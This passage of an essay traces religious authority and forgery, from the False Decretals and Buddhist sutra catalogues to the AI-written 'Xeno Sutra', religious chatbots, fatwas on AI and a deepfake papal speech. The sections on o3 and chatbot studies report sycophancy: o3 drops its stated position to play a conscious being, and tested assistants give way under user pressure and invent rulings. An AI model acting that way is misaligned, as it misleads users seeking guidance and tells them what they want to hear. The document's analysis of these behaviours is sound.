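By 1628 church courts had been using parts of the Decretals for more than seven centuries. Hincmar, archbishop of Reims, quoted one of the letters in 852. In 864 Rothad, a bishop Hincmar was trying to remove, took his case to Pope Nicholas I and used the collection against Hincmar. The reforming popes of the eleventh century brought it into general use at Rome, and Gratian borrowed heavily from it for the *Decretum* in about 1140.

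The *Decretum* was never an official code, but law schools taught from it and church courts used it. It remained part of the Church's working law until a new code replaced the old collections in 1917, so extracts from the forged letters stayed in the lawbooks for almost three centuries after Blondel.

| Rule or claim | Other support | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bishops may appeal to the pope | The Council of Sardica (343) and papal practice since the fifth century | Stayed in force |
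| A dispossessed bishop gets his post back before trial | Roman law, then papal decisions from 864 | Became a standard part of procedure |
| The pope must approve the decisions of every provincial council | Popes had approved some important ones | Never became regular practice |
| Laymen may not accuse bishops | An older Roman forgery | Courts always found a way round it |
| Convicting a bishop takes 72 witnesses | A custom about the number of judges | Never enforced |
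| Constantine gave the popes the West | None | Dropped |

The rules that lasted had support outside the forged letters. The rules that would have made trials unworkable had failed in practice long before anyone exposed the letters as forgeries.

Historians disagree about how much the forgeries changed. The Catholic Encyclopedia argues that the popes would have claimed the same powers without them. Its best evidence is a letter of 863, the year before Rothad reached Rome, in which Nicholas I already claimed the right to intervene in the trial of a bishop who had not appealed to him. He cited the Council of Sardica, which had made no such ruling. The encyclopedia had an interest in this conclusion, since Protestants had long said that papal power rested on forgery. Patzold, in *Gefälschtes Recht aus dem Frühmittelalter*, says the collection played an important part in the growth of papal power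 from the eleventh century on. Both could be right, because forged letters from the first popes would have made it easier for popes who already wanted these powers to persuade others.

Exposure did more damage to the Donation than to the Decretals because the Donation recorded an event. If Constantine never gave away the West, the popes never received it from him, and Valla argued that later emperors could not confirm a gift that had never happened. The Decretals' rules about trials did not depend in the same way on who first wrote them down. Popes had the power to make such rules, and once they had decided cases by them, their own decisions supported the rules whether or not early popes had written them. Despite the false claim about their origin, by Blondel's time the rules rested on adoption and long use, as the authority of the letters to Timothy does for Christians who doubt that Paul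 wrote them.

Defenders of the popes' lands in Italy similarly argued that the Church owned them by prescription, a legal title that comes from long possession. Valla anticipated this argument and replied that prescription requires good faith, and that popes who kept the lands after reading his proof would be holding them by fraud. He also asked why popes had kept getting emperors to confirm the Donation if long possession was enough. His reasoning had little practical effect, and the popes went on ruling much of central Italy until the nineteenth century.

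## Buddhist scripture and the sutra written by ChatGPT

Buddhism has never had an office like the papacy that could approve a text for everyone. According to the *Long Discourses*, part of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, the Buddha named no successor. He told his monks that the teaching and the monastic discipline would be their teacher after he died, probably in the fifth or fourth century BCE. His followers memorised his discourses for centuries before anyone wrote them down, so they needed a way to judge a saying that someone claimed to remember.

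### How to recognise the Buddha's word

The sixteenth of these discourses (Digha Nikaya 16) gives a method for judging whether a teaching is the Buddha's. A monk may claim to have heard the teaching from the Buddha, from a whole community of monks, from several learned elders or from one. In every case, his listeners should neither welcome nor scorn the claim, but learn the words exactly and compare them with the discourses and the discipline. If the words don't fit, the monk has learned them wrongly and his listeners should discard them. If they do fit, his listeners may accept them as the Buddha's.

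A hadith critic would have cared a great deal which of the four claims the monk was making. Under the Buddhist test, a monk gets no credit for saying he heard the Buddha speak, because the test is about content. It doesn't separate the Buddha's own sayings from others that merely agree with him, and a text made out of the discourses would pass easily. The Zen Gateway (2023), a Buddhist website, published verses that ChatGPT had written in the style of the *Dhammapada*, a popular collection of the Buddha's sayings. Their first line, "The mind is the forerunner of all states", is almost the same as the opening of the real *Dhammapada*.

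Another discourse (Anguttara Nikaya 8.8) sets a broader standard. A monk named Uttara gives a talk that impresses Sakka, the king of the gods, who asks whether Uttara thought of it himself or got it from the Buddha. Uttara replies that people carrying grain away from a great heap, whether in baskets or in their hands, would all say it came from the heap. In the same way, he says, whatever is well spoken is the word of the Buddha, and other speakers draw on him.

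Uttara seems to mean that he deserves no credit for his talk. But his words can also mean that any good saying counts as the Buddha's, whoever said it. Followers of Mahayana, the branch of Buddhism that later spread through East Asia and Tibet, used roughly this second reading to defend sutras (discourses of the Buddha) that appeared centuries after his death. The eighth-century Indian monk Shantideva quotes a Mahayana sutra that gives four conditions for inspired speech to count as the Buddha's word. It must be meaningful, agree with the Dharma (the Buddha's teaching), weaken greed and other failings, and show the benefits of nirvana. None of these conditions concerns a text's age, so a book written last year could meet them. Ehrman thinks a book that recent could not have qualified as scripture in the early Church.

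Tibetan Buddhists found a way to accept new texts as old ones. According to the Nyingma school, the eighth-century teacher Padmasambhava hid teachings, called *terma* or treasures, in rocks and lakes, and in the minds of disciples who would recover them in later lives. By tradition, Karma Lingpa found one of these, the *Tibetan Book of the Dead*, in the fourteenth century. Critics from other schools accused some finders of forgery. Finders could point to prophecies that seemed to name them, and a few offered public proof. In the fifteenth century Pema Lingpa, from what is now Bhutan, supposedly dived into a lake with a burning lamp and came up with a treasure and the lamp still alight. Nobody could check a treasure's history before its discovery, so people had to rely on the finder's reputation.

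### The Chinese catalogues

Chinese Buddhists received most of their scriptures as translations from Indian languages, but some Chinese writers composed their own sutras and presented them as translations. Dao'an, a monk who organised translation work, complained that such people were mixing sand with gold, and his catalogue, compiled in 374, listed 26 scriptures he thought false. The catalogue no longer survives, but the monk Sengyou copied much of it into his own, finished in about 515.

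The cataloguers mainly wanted to know who had translated a text and whether an Indian original had existed. They checked older catalogues and prefaces that recorded where and when a translator had worked. Many early translations were anonymous, so a missing name was not enough to reject a text, and the cataloguers also considered its style and content. They listed texts they couldn't settle separately, as doubtful. In 730 the monk Zhisheng completed the most influential catalogue, in which he accepted 1,076 works, classed 14 as doubtful and rejected 392 as spurious.

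Zhisheng rejected a sutra on the kindness of parents as a human invention because it mentioned Ding Lan and Guo Ju, Chinese heroes famous for devotion to their parents. Valla used the same kind of argument about the satraps in the Donation of Constantine. Copies of the sutra without the Chinese names also circulated, probably because someone had removed the names to meet the objection.

Sengyou had a harder case in Sengfa, a scholar's daughter who began at eight or nine to sit with her eyes closed and recite scriptures that nobody had taught her. People wrote down 21 of them. She became a nun and died in 505 while still in her teens. Sengyou put her scriptures in the doubtful class because they did not come from the Buddha's mouth and no master had translated them. He did not accuse her of fraud, and he admitted that he felt pulled both ways.

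A false translator's name could mislead the cataloguers. The *Brahma's Net Sutra* sets out ten major and 48 minor rules for Buddhists who want to help all living beings reach awakening, including a ban on eating meat. Its translation is credited to Kumarajiva, the most famous translator in Chinese Buddhism, and it has a preface under the name of one of his pupils. A catalogue of 594 put it among the doubtful works. Three years later Fei Changfang, who often credited translators without good evidence, listed it as Kumarajiva's, and Zhisheng accepted the attribution. Most modern scholars think someone in China wrote it in the fifth century. One sign of Chinese authorship is that it equates the rules with obedience to parents, a very Chinese concern.

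The discovery has made little difference to Buddhists who live by these rules. Chinese monks and nuns still take vows based on the *Brahma's Net Sutra*, and in 822 the Japanese court allowed the Tendai school to ordain monks under the sutra's rules. The scholar of Buddhism Donald Lopez notes that the Chinese canon contains both Indian and Chinese works. Like the rules in the False Decretals, those in the sutra came to draw their authority from centuries of use.

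### A conversation with o3

On 18 April 2025 Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London who also works part-time for Google, had a conversation of 29 turns and about 13,700 words with o3, a model that OpenAI had just released in ChatGPT. Shanahan's transcript, *Cosmopsychism and the Xeno Sutra* (2025), records how the text came about.

Shanahan began with cosmopsychism, the theory that the universe is conscious and that individual minds are aspects of it. He then suggested that the right conversation might be enough to make an AI conscious. o3 answered that its parameters were frozen after training and that no such conversation existed yet. Shanahan told it not to back away from the possibility, greeted it as a new being and invited it to role-play "the being you want to become", which it did. He then sent the character to meet Maitreya, whom Buddhists expect as the next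 Buddha.

Shanahan then asked for the sutra. He wrote that o3 and Maitreya were now one, outside time and space, and that Maitreya was giving o3 a message for humanity and all later sentient beings. He called this message the Xeno Sutra and described it as barely legible, with an alien beauty that no living human could fully grasp. He generated four versions and kept the third, which o3 wrote after four seconds of visible thinking time.

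ChatGPT's sutra has twelve short verses and starts with "Thus have I heard", as sutras traditionally do. The first verse continues, "A seed without center breathes, and the breath is a corridor." Later verses include an invented mantra, *ka la ré ōm*, along with galaxies, "velvet integers" and an Egyptian hieroglyph that opens onto a library. One verse reads, "What writes the writer who writes these lines?"

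### What Shanahan and colleagues argue

Shanahan discussed the text in *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a paper written with Tara Das, an independent researcher in India, and Robert Thurman, an American scholar of Tibetan Buddhism. They say that the text is not a sutra in any traditional sense, because o3 was role-playing and its output was fiction, but that it could still have meaning and value for Buddhists.

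Most of the paper is a close reading of the Xeno Sutra, and it finds the main theme to be emptiness, the Buddhist idea that nothing exists independently of other things. In the third verse, each of the mantra's four notes contains the other three, so striking one sounds them all. The second verse folds a corridor until inside and outside change places, which the paper reads as a challenge to the division between a mind and its world. The Indian philosopher Nagarjuna argued against such divisions, and the paper holds that the sutra does something similar with images.

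The paper also finds a disguised description of how language models work in the poem. A "lattice" that blooms between syllables stands for the neural network computing the next word, and the instruction "Choose none, read all" stands for training, in which a model cannot pick its texts. On this reading, the AI in the poem can recite the teaching but lacks insight until Maitreya takes it apart.

The team searched the internet for 27 phrases to check whether o3 had copied its best lines. They found no match for 21, and the matches for the other six were mostly unrelated or later than o3's release. This is decent evidence that the wording was new, but weaker evidence that the imagery was, since Shanahan and colleagues say that mirrors, echoes and fractures are common in chatbots' spiritual conversations.

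They claim only that meaning and value can be found in the text. They accept that someone might credit the user who wrote the prompts, the people whose writing o3 learned from, or the readers who interpreted the result for the meaning. Their limited claim is easy to defend, but they decline to say where the meaning comes from, which is the question that matters most for authority.

### The prompt, the choice and the commentary

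Shanahan's prompts shaped much of the sutra. According to Tibetan tradition, the Indian philosopher Asanga received five treatises from Maitreya in a vision, and the paper cites this to show that Buddhists have long accepted revealed texts. The prompts gave o3 nearly the same story, so the miraculous origin was Shanahan's idea. They also introduced themes that the paper later finds in the verses, through the phrase "outside time and outside space" and the merging of o3 with Maitreya. Shanahan asked for something that nobody could fully understand, which made it hard to count any line as a failure. But o3 also contributed a good deal, including a mantra, a library and velvet integers, none of which he asked for.

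His choice among the four versions probably mattered less. If a reader ranked every version the prompt might produce from worst to best, the best of *n* random versions would on average be *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up. For four versions that is 80 per cent, which is good but not exceptional. For 400 it would be 99.75 per cent. The transcript contains only the version Shanahan chose, so readers can't compare it with the three he rejected. He also regenerated at least three other replies, including o3's first explanation of the mantra.

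The paper presents its interpretation as the beginning of a commentarial tradition, but o3 had already given Shanahan a very similar reading of the mantra.

| Syllable | Description in the sutra | o3's explanation | The paper's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ka* | A fracture | The first break between self and world | The first division, which separates self from other |
| *la* | A mirror | Memory and self-reference | Thought and language turning in on themselves |
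| *ré* | Lightning | Sudden novelty or insight | The flash of insight at the Buddha's awakening |
| *ōm* | A hush | Everything settling back into silence | A return to unity and silence |

o3 also suggested that the library meant an AI's training data and that the twelve verses echoed the twelve links of dependent origination, a Buddhist account of how suffering arises. Both ideas appear in the paper. The human authors added a great deal of learning, such as comparisons with Nagarjuna and Wittgenstein, and they dropped some of o3's worse ideas. o3 had said, for example, that the verses matched the twelve cyclic permutations of the mantra and gave the sum as 4!/4, which is actually six.

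Expert readers can find depth in many things. The paper quotes Dogen, a thirteenth-century Japanese Zen master, who wrote that some scriptures use words that sprout like grasses in a field. If a field can be scripture, finding meaning in the Xeno Sutra doesn't show much. A better test would give specialists several unlabelled texts, including the three rejected versions, a human imitation and an obscure genuine sutra, and ask which they found most worthwhile. Shanahan and colleagues did not try this. Knowing that ChatGPT wrote a text may also bias readers against it. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, published an article about a forty-line ChatGPT poem in the combined styles of Shantideva and Milton. The article's writer gave up after eight lines and thought the poem read like an imitation of poetry.

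Press responses to the Xeno Sutra were mostly friendly. A Vox column, reposted by QOSHE as *AI can write you a new Bible. But is it meaningful?* (2025), agreed that the text rewards the close reading that people give to the Bible. Brown, in *AI, Wittgenstein and Buddhism*, called it one of the most fascinating experiments ever done with a chatbot, but observed that its merits may not be apparent to readers not steeped in Buddhist thought. That seems right, and it suggests that much of the text's value comes from readers such as Thurman.

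A more serious objection comes from research on AI and Buddhist teaching in general. Krägeloh and Berryman (2026), in *Can AI Facilitate Genuine Nondualist Understanding?*, discuss the insight that self and world are not really separate. They were impressed by two dialogues written for them, one by ChatGPT between a Zen master and a language model, and one by Claude between an AI master and a human meditator. But Buddhist traditions treat years of frustration and confusion as part of reaching this insight, and a chatbot offers a fluent answer at once, so the reader may end up with what Krägeloh and Berryman call "simulated understanding". They think AI could still help with preparation, such as explaining concepts, and they want experiments to test this.

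Their worry applies more to someone who asks for a sutra than to someone who studies one closely, as Shanahan and colleagues recommend. A difficult text can provide the struggle no matter who wrote it, but a reader who gets stuck can now ask the model for the answer, as Shanahan did.

### Unlimited supply

Shanahan and colleagues point out that they could have generated 400 versions instead of four. They could then have replaced Maitreya with another Buddha for 400 more, or changed the earlier conversation and generated others. At one version a minute, a user could match the number of works in Zhisheng's canon in about eighteen hours, though most of his works are far longer. Something similar is already happening in publishing. The Wild Hunt's *Study Reports AI-Generated Books Flood Witchcraft and Religious Publishing* (2026) describes a study that found high rates of probable AI authorship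 in religious books.

The paper argues that an abundance of texts is a problem only when it leads to overconsumption. Endless versions of the Dharma are nothing new, and the paper cites a Mahayana sutra in which the Buddha never speaks a word but everyone hears teaching suited to them. To illustrate overconsumption, it compares one fine truffle with a plate of cheap chocolate cake. It recommends choosing a few texts carefully and studying them in depth. A text would then gain value according to the depth of the commentary it draws.

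This proposal bases authority on reception, which is weak evidence when a model can also write the commentary. o3 wrote its own commentaries in the same conversation, including two in the voices of ninth-century Zen masters. The proposal would have to count only human commentary, and readers would need some way to recognise it.

The Chinese cataloguers' questions are more practical for large numbers of texts, because a cataloguer can reject a thousand texts for lacking a translator or an original without judging their merits. A cataloguer would reject the Xeno Sutra at once, since its origin is better documented than that of almost any scripture and nobody claims that it came from India. But a dishonest user could have a model fabricate the missing evidence. Shanahan and colleagues print a Tibetan translation of the Xeno Sutra by Google's Gemini 2.5, and someone could remove the label from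 such a text and circulate it as an old Tibetan work, with the English as its translation. Few readers could detect this. *84000 and AI*, a paper from 84000, a project that translates Buddhist scripture into English, warns that AI translations are often fluent and that readers who don't know the source language may struggle to judge them.

The paper's other warning is that developers tend to train models in ways that make them eager to please, so a user who wants to be a god's chosen messenger may find a model that confirms it. Shanahan's transcript shows how little persuasion this can take. Two messages after o3 had said that no incantation could make it conscious, it accepted his invitation to bloom, and soon after it vowed, in character, to try to remember their conversation. Shanahan knew he was directing a performance, but a user who didn't might have taken the same replies as sincere.

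This also weakens the idea that the Dharma may take a different form for each hearer. The test in the *Long Discourses* required monks to compare a new teaching with texts they had not written and could not change to suit themselves. A private sutra from a model that tends to please its user has no such check unless the reader compares it with the older texts or shows it to someone else. Shanahan and colleagues liken this use of AI to a potent, mind-altering drug. They recommend regular reality checks with family, friends or human teachers, especially for psychologically vulnerable people.

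## Religious advice from chatbots and the rulings on it

Far more people ask chatbots about existing scriptures than ask for a new one, as Murray Shanahan did with the Xeno Sutra. According to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT receives about 70 million enquiries about religion a week. In the year to September, 45 per cent of them concerned Islam and 34 per cent Christianity. About 22 million a week concerned the meaning of religious texts, 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. OpenAI added that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", but when someone asks whether a practice is allowed, the chatbot usually gives a decision.

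### Who makes the chatbots

Many people use products built for one religion. Anné Verhoef, a philosopher in South Africa, tested five of the most popular chatbots that speak as Jesus. North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel* reports that Verhoef concluded that for-profit companies make them and that no church has created or endorsed them. Text with Jesus costs $50 a year, and Ask Jesus claimed 30,000 monthly users within three days. Verhoef worries that companies that depend on subscriptions and advertising will shape the theology to keep people talking.

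An app called AI Jesus is hardly a forgery, since the people who download it don't expect to reach Jesus himself. But the name still gives the app some authority, as Salvian hoped the name Timothy would for his own writing.

Most Islamic chatbots don't impersonate anyone sacred. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) compares about twenty of them. Ask AiDeen, part of the prayer app Muslim Pro, cites the Quran and hadith, but its makers reveal little about the underlying model. SheikhGPT plays a virtual scholar, and WisQu serves Shi'is. Ansari retrieves passages from the Quran and hadith before it answers. Its developers publish its code and report 140,000 conversations in their paper, *Ansari* (2026).

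Governments run more cautious systems. Dubai's religious affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, which answered a fixed set of common questions, and Saudi authorities put robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca that can connect pilgrims to a scholar by video. The authority of Dubai's system comes from adoption, because officials settled the list beforehand and the machine only delivers the answers.

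Some clergy have also made their own chatbots. Justin Lester, the pastor of a Baptist church in Vallejo, California, built an AI version of himself to advise church members when he is unavailable, according to Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself*. Its answers go out under his name, but he has not read each one. Other AI teachers are not modeled on a real person. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) quotes a Hindu monk, Swami Sarvapriyananda, who thinks AI may help with information but "can't actually transmit spirituality".

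Users are often less strict about religious advice from chatbots than the rulings on it, up to a point. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh. A 52-year-old woman who knew little scripture asked AI for verses relevant to stress at the office or family expectations, and described AI as a kind of bridge. But participants objected to systems that simulate a divine presence, and to answers that treat many regional traditions as one.

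### How models lean between faiths

A general chatbot has no declared religion, but it may still favour some over others. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested 20 models on 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic. In each question, a user had held one identity all their life, felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The test covered all 182 possible changes (14 × 13) and produced 3,640 answers. Another model, GPT 5.4, rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also rated 28 of the answers, and GPT 5.4's ratings were within a point of theirs 88 per cent of the time.

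For each religion *r*, the researchers compared the average rating for joining it, *J*, with the average rating for leaving it, *L*. They then averaged the gaps over all *R* religions:

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) × Σ |*J*ᵣ − *L*ᵣ|

A model scores zero if it encourages every change equally or discourages every change equally. All 20 models scored above zero. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model encouraged leaving were 58 per cent higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it encouraged joining were 67 per cent lower.

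The averages obscure large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion, while the others tended to encourage it. Someone with doubts about their faith could therefore get opposite advice depending on which chatbot they asked.

Unequal treatment of religions is not necessarily bias, since some do not accept converts and some impose serious consequences on members who leave. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought up the group's failed prophecies and the psychological harm that former members report. A rabbi might well have done the same, but the rabbi's commitments would be obvious to the person asking. Israelsen and colleagues think the differences between models are too large to come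 from the training text alone, and they suspect post-training, in which companies refine a model's behaviour. If so, company staff have influenced religious advice, perhaps without meaning to.

The study has limits. Each conversation consisted of one message from a user with no history, and the rating instructions described the task as detecting bias, which may have encouraged the judge to find some. The study also did not test whether such answers change what people do.

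Models also give way to users who insist or make personal appeals, as all eight assistants tested by Kadous and Olsen (2026) did. *JaleesBench* judged the assistants by a hadith that compares a good companion to a perfume seller and a bad one to a blacksmith, because each leaves something on you. Adding a one-page guide to the prompt raised general models' scores from about 0.25 to about 0.85, and a single instruction to stay steadfast raised one Islamic assistant's score after pressure from 0.48 to 0.84.

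Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, found something similar with 14 models and 120 Christian scenarios. Structured instructions improved every model, by about 4 points on average. The gain was nearly 11 points on recognising when someone needed a pastor, a doctor, a lawyer or the emergency services. Both results suggest that models can do better than they do by default, and that whoever writes the hidden instructions has a good deal of power over the advice.

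### How often chatbots get Islamic law wrong

Instructions are less help when a model doesn't know the answer. Islamic law is a good test of this, because the four main Sunni schools give different but legitimate answers to many questions. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) took 120 questions, mostly about worship, from an Arabic encyclopedia of the four schools' positions. They asked each model for every school's answer in English and in Arabic, which made 960 answers per model. GPT-4o did best, with 46 per cent fully correct in English and 28 per cent in Arabic. In English it got 56 per cent right for the Hanafi school and 37 per cent for the Maliki, perhaps because the web has more Hanafi material.

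Muslim jurists have a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. Atif and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, and threatened them with jail for mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined about 90 per cent of the Arabic questions and got nearly all of the rest right. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45 per cent wrong. The percentages are rough because this part of the test had only 48 questions in each language, but they show a trade-off, since a model that refuses most questions does little harm but is also not very useful.

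*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 718 tasks based on 38 legal texts from seven schools, Sunni and Shi'i. The best, GPT-5, got 67.65 per cent right, and 21.25 per cent of its answers contained invented material. It declined to answer 0.1 per cent of the time. Only two of the nine models improved by more than one percentage point when they were shown worked examples beforehand.

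They did worst on tasks that human experts find only moderately hard, such as listing the exact conditions of a contract. They scored better on harder reasoning tasks, but Elmahjub and colleagues think long, general answers made them look more competent than they were. Six of the nine also accepted false assumptions built into questions more than 40 per cent of the time, and the worst did so 86 per cent of the time. A user who has misunderstood a rule may therefore come away more sure of the mistake.

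Elmahjub's team ran the same test on Ansari, a specialised assistant, and found it no more accurate. It got 64.5 per cent right and declined 0.4 per cent. An earlier version built on a Claude model had scored slightly higher but accepted false assumptions far more often. The developers moved to a Gemini model because of the gap on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

Accuracy is rising quickly. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) tested models on twelve types of question about the Quran, hadith and law. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, scored below 50 per cent on ten of the twelve, while GPT-5.2 scored 80 per cent or more on eleven. Citations have improved less. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) compared six chatbots and found that incomplete citations were still a significant weakness, and that several chatbots sometimes gave one simple ruling where the schools disagree.

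### Fourteen fatwas on yoga

Muslim scholars disagree about yoga because of its Hindu origins, and many of their fatwas on it are online. Jana (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o in June 2025 what each of 14 scholars or institutions had ruled on yoga. By Jana's count, GPT-4o was right six times and wrong eight, and every error made the ruling more permissive than it was.

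Some of the errors were serious. Asked about the preacher Assim al-Hakeem, ChatGPT linked to the video in which he forbids yoga but reported that he allows it, and supported this with quotations from a different man called al-Hakeem. For a Zambian institution, it cited a fatwa about cupping as a fertility treatment. In two cases it denied that a fatwa existed and guessed that the body would permit yoga, although the body had published its ban on its website.

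Jana's figures probably overstate the problem, because some of the answers marked wrong look defensible on his own summaries of the fatwas.

| What the fatwa ruled | Number | Right, by Jana's count |
|---|---|---|
| Yoga is forbidden in any form | 7 | 2 |
| Yoga is allowed as plain exercise | 4 | 4 |
| Yoga is objectionable, but the exercises alone seem to be allowed | 3 | 0 |

In all three cases in the last row, ChatGPT reported that purely physical yoga was acceptable. If those answers are correct, it got nine of 14 right. The permissive tilt is less striking than it sounds, because a flat ban can only be misreported as more permissive than it is. But ChatGPT still got five of the seven clear bans wrong, which is a poor record for anyone who wants to know what their own scholars think.

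Jana compares the habit of citing Wikipedia and Reddit instead of the fatwas to a broken isnad, the chain of transmitters that supports a hadith. The comparison is fair when a model reports someone else's ruling, but none of these tests measured whether a model can give a good fatwa of its own. Atif and colleagues tested the schools' settled rulings and left fatwas out, because a mufti fits a fatwa to the situation of the person who asks.

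### What religious authorities have ruled

That fit is the main reason Egypt gives for its ban. On 22 September 2025 the Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, answered a Muslim who often asked several AI applications about problems in daily life. His answer is fatwa 8784 of Dar al-Ifta, the Egyptian state body that issues fatwas, titled *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* (roughly, "The ruling on using AI applications to seek a fatwa"). He wrote that Muslims may not rely on AI for a fatwa because no program so far has a mufti's learning and human flexibility, or takes account of how a ruling changes with time, place and personal circumstances. He accepted that AI performs some tasks as well as experts do, but only in limited fields far from this one. He ruled that AI itself is permissible, and that using it is as lawful as the purpose it serves.

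The ban depends on who issues the fatwa, which has to come from someone with a mufti's abilities. A model that reproduced every school's rulings perfectly would still not qualify, because it might not ask whether the questioner is ill, travelling or in debt. But Ayyad's reason is about what programs can do, and he qualified it with "so far". If a model asked the right questions and weighed the answers as well as a mufti, Ayyad would need a different reason to forbid it.

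al-Sharif (2026), in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, supplies one. It isn't a formal ruling. Al-Sharif lists the traditional conditions for a mufti, who must be a Muslim, pious, of sound mind and able to bear responsibility for the verdict. Greater accuracy would not help a program meet these. He also argues that AI can't tell a stronger legal opinion from a weaker one, and that reason could expire like Ayyad's.

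Al-Sharif lets muftis use AI to collect opinions, index evidence and search old fatwas, provided they review everything and tell the questioner that the fatwa is human work. The mufti gives the text its authority by adopting it, much as the presiding officers of Congress do by signing a bill, though the officers don't have to read the bill first.

The hadith about judges gives this position some support. In it, Muhammad says that a jurist who makes a sincere effort but reaches the wrong answer still earns a reward. Atif and colleagues cite it to suggest that legal reasoning may be an inherently human activity, because the tradition values the effort as well as the answer. Jana goes further, arguing that a machine's answer has no religious validity even when it matches a real scholar's. This view is hard to refute if one accepts its premises, but it matters less to someone who only wants to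 know what the Hanafi school teaches about fasting. That person could find the same information in a book, where the question of effort doesn't arise.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, took up AI in Doha in May 2025. International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes AI permissible by default under six conditions:

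- Its purpose, use, funding and results are lawful.
- It brings benefit and prevents harm.
- It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It protects information, rights and freedoms.
- It does not threaten individuals, society or national security.
- People use it honestly, with proper documentation and transparency.

The resolution does not mention fatwas, so it neither supports nor contradicts the Egyptian ban. Ayyad also starts from the view that AI is permissible in itself. The resolution's conditions mostly concern content and use, and nearly all of them would apply unchanged to a perfectly accurate model, though accuracy would make it easier to show a benefit. Only the sixth and last condition concerns where a text came from, and an undisclosed AI fatwa would presumably break it even if the fatwa were correct. The academy also recommended a study of whether AI could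 have legal personality, which matters because al-Sharif's argument assumes that a program can't be responsible for anything.

Catholic bishops have argued less about accuracy. In November 2026 the Austrian bishops' conference adopted its first rules on AI, which take effect once its official gazette publishes them. Under the central rule, quoted in the conference's statement in Kathpress' *Pfarrgemeinderatswahlen, KI-Regeln, Lebensschutz, Familien, Klimaschutz, Personalia*, AI may only play a supporting part in the sacraments, preaching, liturgy and pastoral care, and nobody may use it to replace human relationships, pastoral conversations, community or rituals. Each diocese must appoint someone responsible for AI.

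The bishops' reason is that personal encounter is irreplaceable. Of the five grounds, this is closest to origin because it concerns who is present, although the bishops are protecting a relationship more than a text. The reason would hold however good the models became, since even a perfect answer from a machine is not a conversation with a priest. The central rule is less clear about sermons that a model largely wrote, because the priest who preaches one is present in person and the rule does not settle how much drafting counts as support.

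The rules follow Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a letter on Catholic social teaching issued earlier in 2026. The Austrian bishops welcomed it that June in a statement carried by Kathpress' *Künstliche Intelligenz, Ordensleben, Vorsitzendenwahl*. In the passages they quote, Leo calls for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that serve domination, exclusion and death. He wants decisions about technology never to be separated from conscience and responsibility, and he describes an urgent duty to remain deeply human. These passages concern power in society, and none deals with chatbots that give religious advice. A Catholic who applied them to such a chatbot would object that nobody's conscience stands behind its answers. That objection is also about where the answers come from, so better answers would not meet it.

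### The speech Pope Leo never gave

Rules about who may give religious advice don't help people who think they are hearing the pope. In May 2025, within two weeks of Pope Leo's election, a 36-minute video posted on YouTube appeared to show him reading a speech to Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. The speech opened by greeting Traoré as "son of African soil, defender of his people", according to Catholic Connect's *Fake message to President of Burkina Faso attributed to Pope* (2025). It then discussed the Church's entanglement with colonialism. Catholic News Agency's *Fact check* found that the video had nearly a million views by 19 May.

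The video's makers had taken footage of Leo's audience with journalists on 12 May and altered his lips to match an AI-generated speech. America Magazine reported that the voice did not have his accent, but few viewers knew how an American who had been pope for less than two weeks should sound. Dionysius of Alexandria could compare Revelation with a Gospel and a letter whose author he thought he knew, but Leo had given hardly any speeches as pope, so it was difficult to test the style or content of the fake speech.

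The video may not have begun as a forgery. Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* (2025) found that whoever first shared it had attached a note calling it fiction, but within a few days other people were passing it on as real. Salvian's explanation did not protect his tract from a similar mistake either, though that took about a thousand years.

Vatican News responded on 21 May in several languages. It explained how the video was made and told readers that all of Leo's speeches and messages since his election were on the Vatican website, where they could check a quotation before sharing it. The Vatican relied on its own record of what Leo had said, so it did not need to argue about the video's content, some of which a pope might plausibly have said.

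This is an argument from silence, but a much stronger one than Eusebius's, because the Vatican itself publishes the list and a 36-minute address to a head of state would be on it. The forger of the False Decretals filled gaps that readers already knew about, and a complete, up-to-date list leaves fewer gaps to fill. The argument is weaker for a private remark or a phone call, which might be genuine but unpublished.

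It also works only for people who check. The notice came two days after the video had reached nearly a million views, and on 27 May DW's *Fact check* (2025) was still examining other fake images and videos of the new pope.

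## Invented sources in court papers, judgments and official reports

Courts publish their decisions, so people can usually check whether a court really decided a case. In common-law countries such as England, the United States and India, a past decision, or *precedent*, can bind later judges.

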